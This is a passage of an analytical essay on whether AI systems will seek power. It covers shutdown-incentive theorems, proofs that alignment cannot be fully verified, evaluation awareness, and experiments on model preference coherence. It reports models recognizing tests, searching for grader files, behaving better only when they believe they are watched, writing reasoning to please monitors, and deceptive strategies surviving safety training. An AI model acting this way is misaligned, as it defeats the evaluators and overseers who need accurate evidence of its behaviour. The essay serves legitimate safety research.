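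How the theorems treat shutdown also matters. In the model by Turner and colleagues, an agent that shuts down keeps collecting that state's reward forever, while in this one it collects the reward only once. Because rewards are never negative, this gives staying on an advantage from the start. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9, that the agent can stay in any of nine other states forever, and that the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. Staying in a state forever is then worth ten times its reward, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times that of every other state. The chance of this is one in ten billion, compared with one in ten if the agent keeps collecting the shutdown reward.

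### What random goals would favor

Some philosophers have asked what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia with random desires, which on average favor no possible world over any other. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. So random desires alone don't make her more likely to prefer acquiring resources to gardening, for example.

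In more complicated decisions, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance and actions that leave her more choices later. In many decisions, she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.) Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

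The bias toward later choices affects the small case, where Sia would compare shutdown with the best of nine alternatives. But it isn't a bias toward staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her but offers the same choice again if she survives. Many more plans begin with playing, so if Sia's desires are random and she sticks to a plan chosen at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

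A bias also doesn't make the favored action likely. When people pick a number between one and a billion, they choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. The biases can also conflict. In an online discussion, Gallow said that plans for seeking power may be favored because they are more numerous but disfavored because they leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which effect would be larger.

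Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is somewhat more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that leads to final outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he doubts that coherence arguments justify this. He also assigns its utilities at random, without favoring any outcome. In his sense, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one option makes available every distribution that another does, and more, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent will choose it with probability 1.

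These results may look trivial, and Gallow warns that some definitions of power make it useful automatically. Tarsney replies that the results have consequences for behavior, since an agent that prefers a more powerful position may also take some risk to reach it. The results also support the claim that survival is useful, because a living agent can do nothing, as a dead one must, but can also do other things. This is compatible with the Russian roulette example, in which the safe option keeps Sia alive but leaves her no further choices.

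But real options usually involve trade-offs. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out one of them, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

| Agent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
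| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts both agents' choices. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which ones a random agent is more likely to choose unless we know something about its goals.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence has some truth to it but may have limited predictive value. It would be more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximizers would pursue that chance unless they already had very good alternatives or would have to give up a lot to try. Instrumental convergence might be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do in a world of many powerful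 agents, where none could hope for so much power. He adds that the exact odds hardly matter for safety, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But he offers no argument that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random.

### Which kind of power

The theorems differ in what their authors define, assume and prove:

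| Source | Definition of power or power-seeking | Main assumptions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | success at achieving goals, averaged over many reward functions | optimal behavior in a finite model; every rearrangement counts equally | keeping options open wins or ties the count |
| Turner and Tadepalli | reaching outcomes in the larger set | n swaps of the settings can redirect the choice | settings that favor the larger set win by at least n to 1 |
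| Krakovna and Kramar | avoiding shutdown | a random goal that fits training; optimal behavior; an entirely new situation | at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favor staying on |
| Tarsney | a wider range of achievable probabilities | expected-utility maximization with random utilities | the agent tends to choose the wider range, where options are comparable |
| Gallow | no single measure | expected-utility maximization with random desires | biases toward predictability, stable desires and later choices |

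None of these conclusions mentions people losing power. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, trace the problem to an ambiguity in the word. They distinguish three things that "power" can mean:

- *Resource control*: command over things that matter to humanity, including money, raw materials and what other people do.
- *Goal-robust power*: being well placed to achieve one's own goal whatever happens, like a chess player who controls the center of the board.
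- *Goal-agnostic power*: being well placed to achieve a wide range of goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has.

The measure used by Turner and colleagues is goal-agnostic, so it depends on which reward functions are averaged. It may help an observer make forecasts, but an AI has no reason to care which goals observers think it might have. It does have reason to seek goal-robust power. People have most to fear from resource control, which the AI's own goal may or may not require. The US presidency brings enormous control over resources, but it would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball. An AI that wanted a large following on Twitter could write scathing posts, pay people to follow it, or take over the world and force them to. The best plan would depend on its abilities and situation.

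Levinstein and Rushing therefore expect an AI with goals to make its plans robust, but they are much less sure that it would seize resources people need. They still estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, partly because it might see people as a threat to its survival or need large amounts of the same raw materials they do.

One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power is at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. An AI that wanted something people would resist would have to gain some of its power by reducing theirs, but the theorems don't establish whether AI systems will want such things.

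## Alignment on inputs nobody has observed

Theorems can't establish what a particular AI system wants, so developers test it. Carlsmith's definitions make the test results hard to interpret, because full alignment depends mostly on inputs that will never occur, and practical alignment depends mostly on inputs the system will receive only after its release.

A household robot's response to an asteroid impact matters for full alignment, but almost certainly not for practical alignment. Practical alignment depends on a finite set of inputs, but nobody knows what they all are, and the dangerous one may look quite ordinary, like a badly worded request in the robot's third year of service.

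A single lapse makes a system misaligned, so the absence of lapses so far doesn't show that it is aligned in either sense. Critics object that an argument based on such a property can't be tested.

### Proofs that no method can check every system

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, asks whether any procedure could certify that an AI system is aligned. An ideal procedure would be:

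- *sound*: it never certifies a misaligned system
- *general*: it covers every possible input and never rejects an aligned system
- *tractable*: its running time doesn't explode as systems get larger

Agarwal argues that a procedure for checking alignment can have any two of three properties, soundness, generality and speed, but not all three. An exhaustive check can be sound and general if it has no time limit. A fast check can be sound if it covers only a limited range of inputs. A fast score, such as a rating from another model, can cover all inputs, but it will sometimes approve a misaligned system.

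Agarwal shows that certification is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which pass each input through their layers once. A fast method that always worked would also solve a huge family of problems with no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For systems that can run any computer program, certification is undecidable, so no procedure gets every case right even with unlimited time.

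Proofs of this kind restate another hard problem as a question about alignment. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses logical formulas, built from variables that can each be true or false. The proof constructs an agent whose input is a setting of a formula's variables. The agent behaves safely if the setting makes the formula true and dangerously if it makes the formula false, so it is safe on every input exactly when the formula is true under every setting. A fast way to check such agents would therefore also be a fast way to check formulas, and nobody has one. A single dangerous setting would prove the agent unsafe, but proving it safe by trying every setting is impractical, because a formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

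The proof of undecidability uses programs instead of formulas. For any program, one can build an assistant that answers requests helpfully and runs one step of the program after each answer. If the program finishes, the assistant starts stealing passwords, so it behaves well forever exactly when the program never finishes. A perfect alignment checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) describes a more adversarial construction, in which a model runs the checker on its own code and uses the result to make the checker's answer wrong.

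Undecidability requires unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with M bits of memory has only 2ᴹ possible states, so one could in principle run it until it finished or repeated a state. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) treats the safety of a fixed, finite system as decidable but shows that deciding it is intractable in the worst case. Decidability therefore gives little practical assurance, since even a few hundred bits allow more states than anyone could check.

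Despite these results, developers might try to achieve practical alignment by checking each action just before the system takes it, but Großmann cites two limits on such checks. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) proved that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm. Ball and colleagues (2026) constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

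### The same record, different goals

The philosopher Marcus Arvan goes further in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He argues that whatever goals people program into a language model, they can never know whether it has learned a misaligned interpretation of those goals until after it misbehaves. He thinks safety testing can at best give the illusion that the problem has gone away.

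The argument relies on underdetermination, which means that any finite body of evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses. A thousand honest answers fit the hypothesis that a model is always honest, but also the hypotheses that it is honest until the 1,001st question, until someone mentions Lisbon, or until 2031. Further tests eliminate some of these hypotheses but always leave infinitely many.

Agarwal makes the related point that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's internal activity but none of its outputs, so behavior alone can't reveal which version someone is testing. This is true, but it is weak evidence that hidden goals are common, because the swap doesn't change what the system pursues in any ordinary sense. The relevant case for Carlsmith's argument is two systems that behave the same way on every test and differently afterward.

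Underdetermination doesn't show that such pairs are common either. A thousand honest answers from a friend also fit the hypothesis that the friend will start lying when someone mentions Lisbon. People reasonably ignore that hypothesis, because many hypotheses can fit the evidence and still be very unlikely taken together. Arvan is right if "know" means "be logically certain", but in that sense nobody knows that tomorrow's bread won't be poisonous. If it means "have good enough reason to rely on", Arvan's conclusion doesn't follow from the number of rival hypotheses.

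It is clearer which hypotheses are too far-fetched to consider about a friend than about an AI system far more capable than current ones. People have long experience of other people, and they share a biology and usually much of an upbringing. Nobody has comparable experience of such AI systems.

### What a million clean tests show

Even if we ignore every far-fetched hypothesis, there is a statistical limit. Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and that developers test it on n inputs drawn independently from the same source as the inputs it will receive in use. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record allows at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

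(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate allowed | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | about 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | about 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

After a million tests without a failure, the system could still fail about 3,000 times in a billion uses. This is an upper limit, since a system that never fails would produce the same record. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, developers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

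Yao argues that society will demand something like that standard for powerful systems, and that even meeting it might not be enough. At one failure per billion decisions, a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days, or 31 times a year. Yao calls each of these failures catastrophic, but that is a separate and much larger assumption, because most systems that make a thousand decisions a second make minor ones.

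Independence is a demanding assumption too. A million rewordings of one scenario are not a million independent tests, because a system that handles one of them properly will probably handle most of the others. Developers might learn a lot from them about how the system handles that scenario but almost nothing about how it handles a different one.

### Models that recognize tests

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Many language models can distinguish the two, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

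In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the evaluation group Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) described models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of being tested 1–2% of the time, and an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning did so 20.6% of the time. More recently, Apollo found this awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. These figures don't form a single trend, because the tests and models differ.

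Other researchers look for this ability with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained probes to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and found that the probes also worked on real-world prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Evaluation awareness grew with size along a power law, so each doubling of a model's size raised it by about the same proportion.

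A probe shows that a model represents the difference between tests and real use, but not that the difference affects what the model does. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed evaluation-aware reasoning from a model's train of thought, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. So at least some of the good behavior in those tests depended on the model believing that it was being tested.

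An experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), which Großmann describes, provides similar evidence. Models trained on texts about how evaluations work refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, possibly because they had learned to recognize the benchmarks.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests*, note that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. A model that misbehaves in an obviously artificial test might behave better in real use, so evaluation awareness affects evidence of danger as well as evidence of safety.

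Models may also recognize more tests than they mention. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, describes a shift toward awareness that models don't put into words. It suggests that Anthropic may have contributed to this shift by accidentally penalizing some of two models' written reasoning during training, which could have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies the problem by comparing a specially prepared model with an ordinary one on 16 sets of prompts, including real conversations with users. If models can recognize tests without mentioning it, a drop in how often they remark on being tested could mean either that they recognize fewer tests or that they mention fewer of the ones they recognize.

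Suppose that a system recognizes 99% of the million clean tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 10,000 then carry any information about real use, and the highest failure rate consistent with them is 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. That is a hundred times the original limit, and it assumes that the unrecognized tests are typical of real use. A system waiting for a good chance to seize power could pass without recognizing any tests, as long as none of them seemed to offer such a chance.

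### Whether worst cases matter

Defenders of AI safety research can reasonably reply that the proofs rule out a method that works for *every* system but leave open how hard it is to check a particular one. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops will clearly finish, even though no procedure can determine for every program whether it finishes. Großmann, who is otherwise pessimistic about alignment, agrees that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* argues that developers could avoid the problem by building models with guarantees from the start, instead of checking arbitrary models afterward.

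Yao replies that worst cases matter more for advanced AI than for ordinary software. A capable system with bad objectives looks for loopholes, so rare situations in which it can do damage may become more common.

This reply conflates worst-case inputs with worst-case systems. An AI that searches for loopholes makes unusual inputs more likely, which is a good reason to worry about inputs that developers haven't tested. But the proof about formulas concerns agents designed to be as hard to check as a logical formula, and searching for loopholes doesn't make an ordinary trained system that hard to check. Whether training produces systems nearly as hard to check is an empirical question. Großmann cites one worrying result, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), that deceptive strategies can survive several kinds of safety training, but removing a strategy is a different task from detecting it.

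Yao also claims that alignment through machine learning is a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they can't write down every rule, Yao argues, but making the result safe would require examples that cover every rule. The same argument would rule out machine learning in general, which works by generalizing from incomplete examples. A program can learn to recognize cats, for instance, without anybody listing all the ways a cat can look. It will make mistakes, which is a serious problem if one mistake could be ruinous, but that doesn't make the method contradictory.

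Agarwal is more careful and treats the limits as a guide to which guarantees are still available. In one experiment, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to give an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound method certified the network on portions covering up to 49% of that region, but returned no verdict on portions covering 64% or more. For the whole region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002, which is too low to be useful.

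The experiment illustrates the trade-off, but a slower, exact method could easily have checked the rest of the region for a network of that size. The difficulty for AI safety is that exact methods become impractical for networks much smaller than a modern language model.

### Reasons that cover untested inputs

Engineers rarely test every condition that their products will face. When they design a bridge, they use what they know about steel and concrete to reason about loads it has never carried. If it can hold 40 tons, it can hold every truck that weighs less, so they don't need to test each one. Yao thinks safety engineering depends on listing every way that a system can fail, and concludes that no AI system could ever meet its standards. But engineers don't need such a list when they have a bound that covers all the cases.

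Some reasoning about AI has the same form. A system with no network connection can't copy itself to another server, whatever input it receives, unless somebody moves it or connects it. This conclusion covers infinitely many untested inputs. But it is about what the system can achieve and leaves open what the system would try to do, so it supports the claim that the system is contained, not that it is aligned.

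A claim about alignment would need similar knowledge of how the system makes its choices. Engineers usually define a target, measure how far a product falls short of it, and accept the product if the shortfall is small enough. Agarwal doubts that this method carries over to alignment. Nobody has an agreed target for alignment, so Agarwal calls the description "99% aligned" "semantically vacuous". The objection is strongest against attempts to certify that a system shares human values in general. Developers can define narrower targets, such as never disabling a monitor, and several of these together would cover much of what Carlsmith means by misaligned power-seeking.

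Knowledge of mechanisms can also change what a clean record shows. Suppose that two people each see a system pass a million independent tests. The first starts out thinking that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After the tests, this person should give only a 0.1% chance that the next billion uses will all go well:

(1,000,000 + 1) / (1,001,000,000 + 1) ≈ 0.001

The second person has studied how the system works and starts 50% confident that it can't fail, spreading the other 50% evenly over all failure rates. After the same tests, this person should be about 99.9999% confident that the next billion uses will go well. Nearly all the difference in the two people's confidence comes from whether they had a reason, before testing, to take seriously a failure rate of exactly zero.

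Research on the internals of AI models may eventually provide such reasons, but for now it is more useful for improving tests. Researchers can use Abdelnabi and Salem's method to steer a model away from internal activity associated with test awareness while they observe its behavior. If the steering works, the test better reflects how the model behaves in real use. However, the model could still be relying on some other sign of a test that the probes missed.

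### What unobservability does to each side

Full alignment can be a meaningful property even though no test could establish it. A system either will or won't behave well on every input it receives, just as a sealed box either does or doesn't contain an odd number of coins. Carlsmith's premises don't require anyone to establish full alignment either. Premise 3 concerns how hard it is to *build* practically PS-aligned systems, not how hard it is to prove that somebody has built one.

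The proofs therefore give less support to predictions of catastrophe than some of the papers presenting them suggest. They would hold even if every AI system ever built were perfectly aligned. They don't show that AI systems will probably seek power, because being unable to verify that a system is safe doesn't mean it is probably unsafe.

A critic who rejects Carlsmith's argument because misalignment is unobservable can't then cite the good behavior of current systems as proof that later ones will be safe. OpenAI says of its own results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

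Passing a safety test is stronger evidence of alignment the more likely a misaligned system would have been to fail it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes treating safety claims as conjectures that have to survive severe tests, rather than as summaries of past successes. For example, someone who gives a system a 30% chance of being misaligned should still give it a 30% chance after it passes a test that aligned and misaligned systems would both certainly pass.

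| Chance that a misaligned system passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 4% |
| 90% | about 28% |
| 100% | 30% |

If misaligned systems nearly always recognize the test and pass it, the result should barely change anyone's estimate. Someone who began at 30% should stay close to 30%, but the result doesn't raise the estimate, so they still need other evidence to defend it, as does someone who began at 1% or 90%.

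Unobservability helps Carlsmith's argument at one point. Premise 3 compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that "look attractive enough to deploy", and if tests can't tell the two apart, a company could release a misaligned system in good faith. This makes mistaken deployment more likely if misaligned systems are common, but it isn't evidence about whether they are. Unobservability also weakens the premise's claim that aligned systems are harder to build. If nobody can recognize practical PS-alignment, developers could achieve it without knowing it, and repeated failures to *prove* a system safe would be poor evidence that safe systems are hard to build.

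## Experiments on whether models have coherent goals

No test can cover every input a system will receive, but researchers can measure how consistent existing models are. On Carlsmith's 2025 account, a dangerous system has to care about outcomes, plan to bring them about, and stick to its plan long enough to gain power. Most experiments on coherence measure kinds of consistency that are easier to test, such as whether a model's answers fit a single ranking or whether it makes the same mistake every time.

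### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choices of 23 language models fit a utility function. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't look like a preference.

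They then looked for utilities that would predict the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a value of 0 into a 50% chance, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. If one set of utilities predicts nearly all of a model's choices, those choices fit a single ranking.

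The fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle like the one with tea, coffee and juice, whereas random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of trios. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its possible results. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

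Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and larger models ranked future changes to their own values lower than smaller models did. But larger models also had a stronger preference against outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, and their moderate preference for other kinds of power didn't grow with scale. So greater coherence didn't come with a stronger preference for coercive power, the kind that worries Carlsmith most.

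These results are good evidence against the view that models choose arbitrarily, but they don't show that models plan. A model can answer every question consistently without doing anything to bring about the outcomes it favors. A published ranking of universities is also perfectly transitive, and it has no goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tend to value a situation according to what it is likely to lead to. This suggests that the models represent how means lead to ends, but planning would also require them to act on that knowledge.

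Utility-fitting measures how consistent a model's preferences are with each other. The philosophical coherence arguments are about this consistency, but the argument for existential risk doesn't strictly need it. A good fit matters mainly as a hint that the model may care about some outcomes.

### Rankings that shift with context

Mazeika and colleagues found similar utilities when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabeled the options or surrounded the questions with unrelated software logs. Researchers who varied other things have found less stability.

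Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models survey questions about values, changing only the order of the answer options or the required reply format (a number or the full text). On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions. They also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* don't replicate when indifference is an allowed answer.

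Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, but it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in either order. They infer that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always answering "A", and they count such answers as a 50–50 preference. This explains the example well, but it means their method has to infer indifference from a quirk in the answers. A model that can state its indifference directly might express it much more often.

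A harder test uses improved versions of the same outcome. Someone who prefers a used bicycle to a kayak should also prefer a new bicycle to the kayak. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and prepared seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passes for a given outcome and alternative if it chooses each version at least as often as any less attractive one.

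Pass rates averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations, ranging from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 with only its initial training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures don't seem to come from confusion about which version is better.

This test is strict because a single small dip in six steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a chance of about 8% at each step would produce a 59.5% pass rate. Ajayi and colleagues also found a statistically reliable trend across the seven versions in 77.2% of cases. The models are therefore better described as mostly orderly with frequent slips than as incoherent.

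Their results count against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%. Reasoning made a larger difference, raising the smallest GPT-5.4 model's pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2%, although it lowered the rate for GLM-4.5. The gains from reasoning are relevant to Carlsmith's argument because a system that plans will usually reason before it acts.

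A model's choices can also depend on the task in which a question appears. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked some questions on their own and others as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

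Some of these shifts concern safety. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none in the other contexts. Tests that used only bare questions would not have shown this.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that one model's choices combine several rankings. Suppose that a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

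- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

A model might use one of three rankings in each conversation, with equal probability: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. Across conversations, it would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, which is a cycle. Its average choices can therefore look incoherent even though its preferences are consistent within every conversation.

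A system that seeks power needs preferences that last as long as its plan, though they can differ between a school essay and a news article. A long plan might involve writing emails, fixing code and moving money, so preferences that change with the task could derail it. The stability of the broad ranking suggests that strong preferences would survive changes of task better than weak ones.

### Whether preferences affect behavior

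Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer, which is closer to what the risk argument depends on. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three AI judges compared the entries without seeing the outcomes.

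| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Even with 1,000 lives at stake, the models did no better work than in a competition with nothing at stake. They were clearly capable of better work, since simply urging them improved it.

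The models did do worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so on these tasks they responded to some consequences but not to their own rankings of outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and that training may explain the effect. The study didn't include the most capable models, and the quality of a short piece of writing may be a poor guide to how hard an agent would work on a long project.

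Other experiments have found that preferences do affect behavior. *Value Leakage* (2026) most directly challenges Zhou and Ackerman. It reports that when an agentic task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives the money. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose and found stable preferences, such as explaining a concept over giving relationship advice. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models.

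*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity that predicts which tasks two open models will choose. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed which task a model completed, so the preferences affected its behavior. But they may belong to the character the model is playing, and a model can play several characters.

The preferences inferred from a model's answers to choice questions don't always carry over to new settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such preferences to predict what models do in the last round of strategic games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual results, most consistently in how much money the models won for themselves.

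A model's preference for one task over another affects its behavior when it chooses between them, but Carlsmith's argument depends on preferences about the world that change how a system behaves while it is doing something else. The donation experiment suggests that models may have such preferences, though the writing competition suggests that models' answers to choice questions are a poor way to find them.

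### Effort toward an assigned goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve a goal. Their measure compares a model's actual performance with random behavior and with the best it could do given its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best possible with its abilities − random)

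A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. In one task, a model has to choose two blocks from a set and build the tallest tower it can. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. If the model picks two at random, the tower averages 15 cm. If it has four blocks to choose from and always finds the two tallest, the tower averages 17 cm. A model that can find the two tallest but builds towers averaging 16 cm scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

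The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing parts of the task separately. They tested eight models in spring 2025, and most fell short of a full score, usually because they took too few measurements. The models could measure a block any number of times, with some random error each time, but they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to reach a full score.

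Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how goal-directed current agents are.

This kind of coherence matters to the risk argument because a system that doesn't make the effort to measure a block twice is unlikely to carry out a difficult takeover. But Everitt and colleagues tested only goals they had put in the prompt. They point out that training a model to give short answers could work against careful measurement, so a low score might reflect commitment to a different goal. High scores are ambiguous too, because a system with bad objectives may behave helpfully to serve those objectives, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness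 in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes.

### Systematic and random errors

If models do pursue wrong goals, their failures should show a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance.

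Suppose that a company asks three systems to order 100 boxes, on two occasions each:

| Boxes ordered | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 80 and 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

If the correct order is 100 boxes, a system that always orders 90 behaves as if it had a slightly wrong goal, while one that orders 90 and then 110 is right on average but unreliable.

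Hägele and colleagues applied this idea to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety, and the researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was random, even among attempts at the same question.

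On easy questions, the share of error that was random was smaller in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of various sizes to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their systematic error fell faster than their random error, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

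That is evidence against treating every failure as the work of a determined agent, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behavior becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 100 to 10 and variance from 100 to 40, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80% even though both kinds of error fell.

The choice of tasks matters more. Bias is defined only when there is a right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks were not seriously wrong. They worry that if developers specify an objective badly, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve. Carlsmith is concerned with those cases, and the study doesn't measure how common they are.

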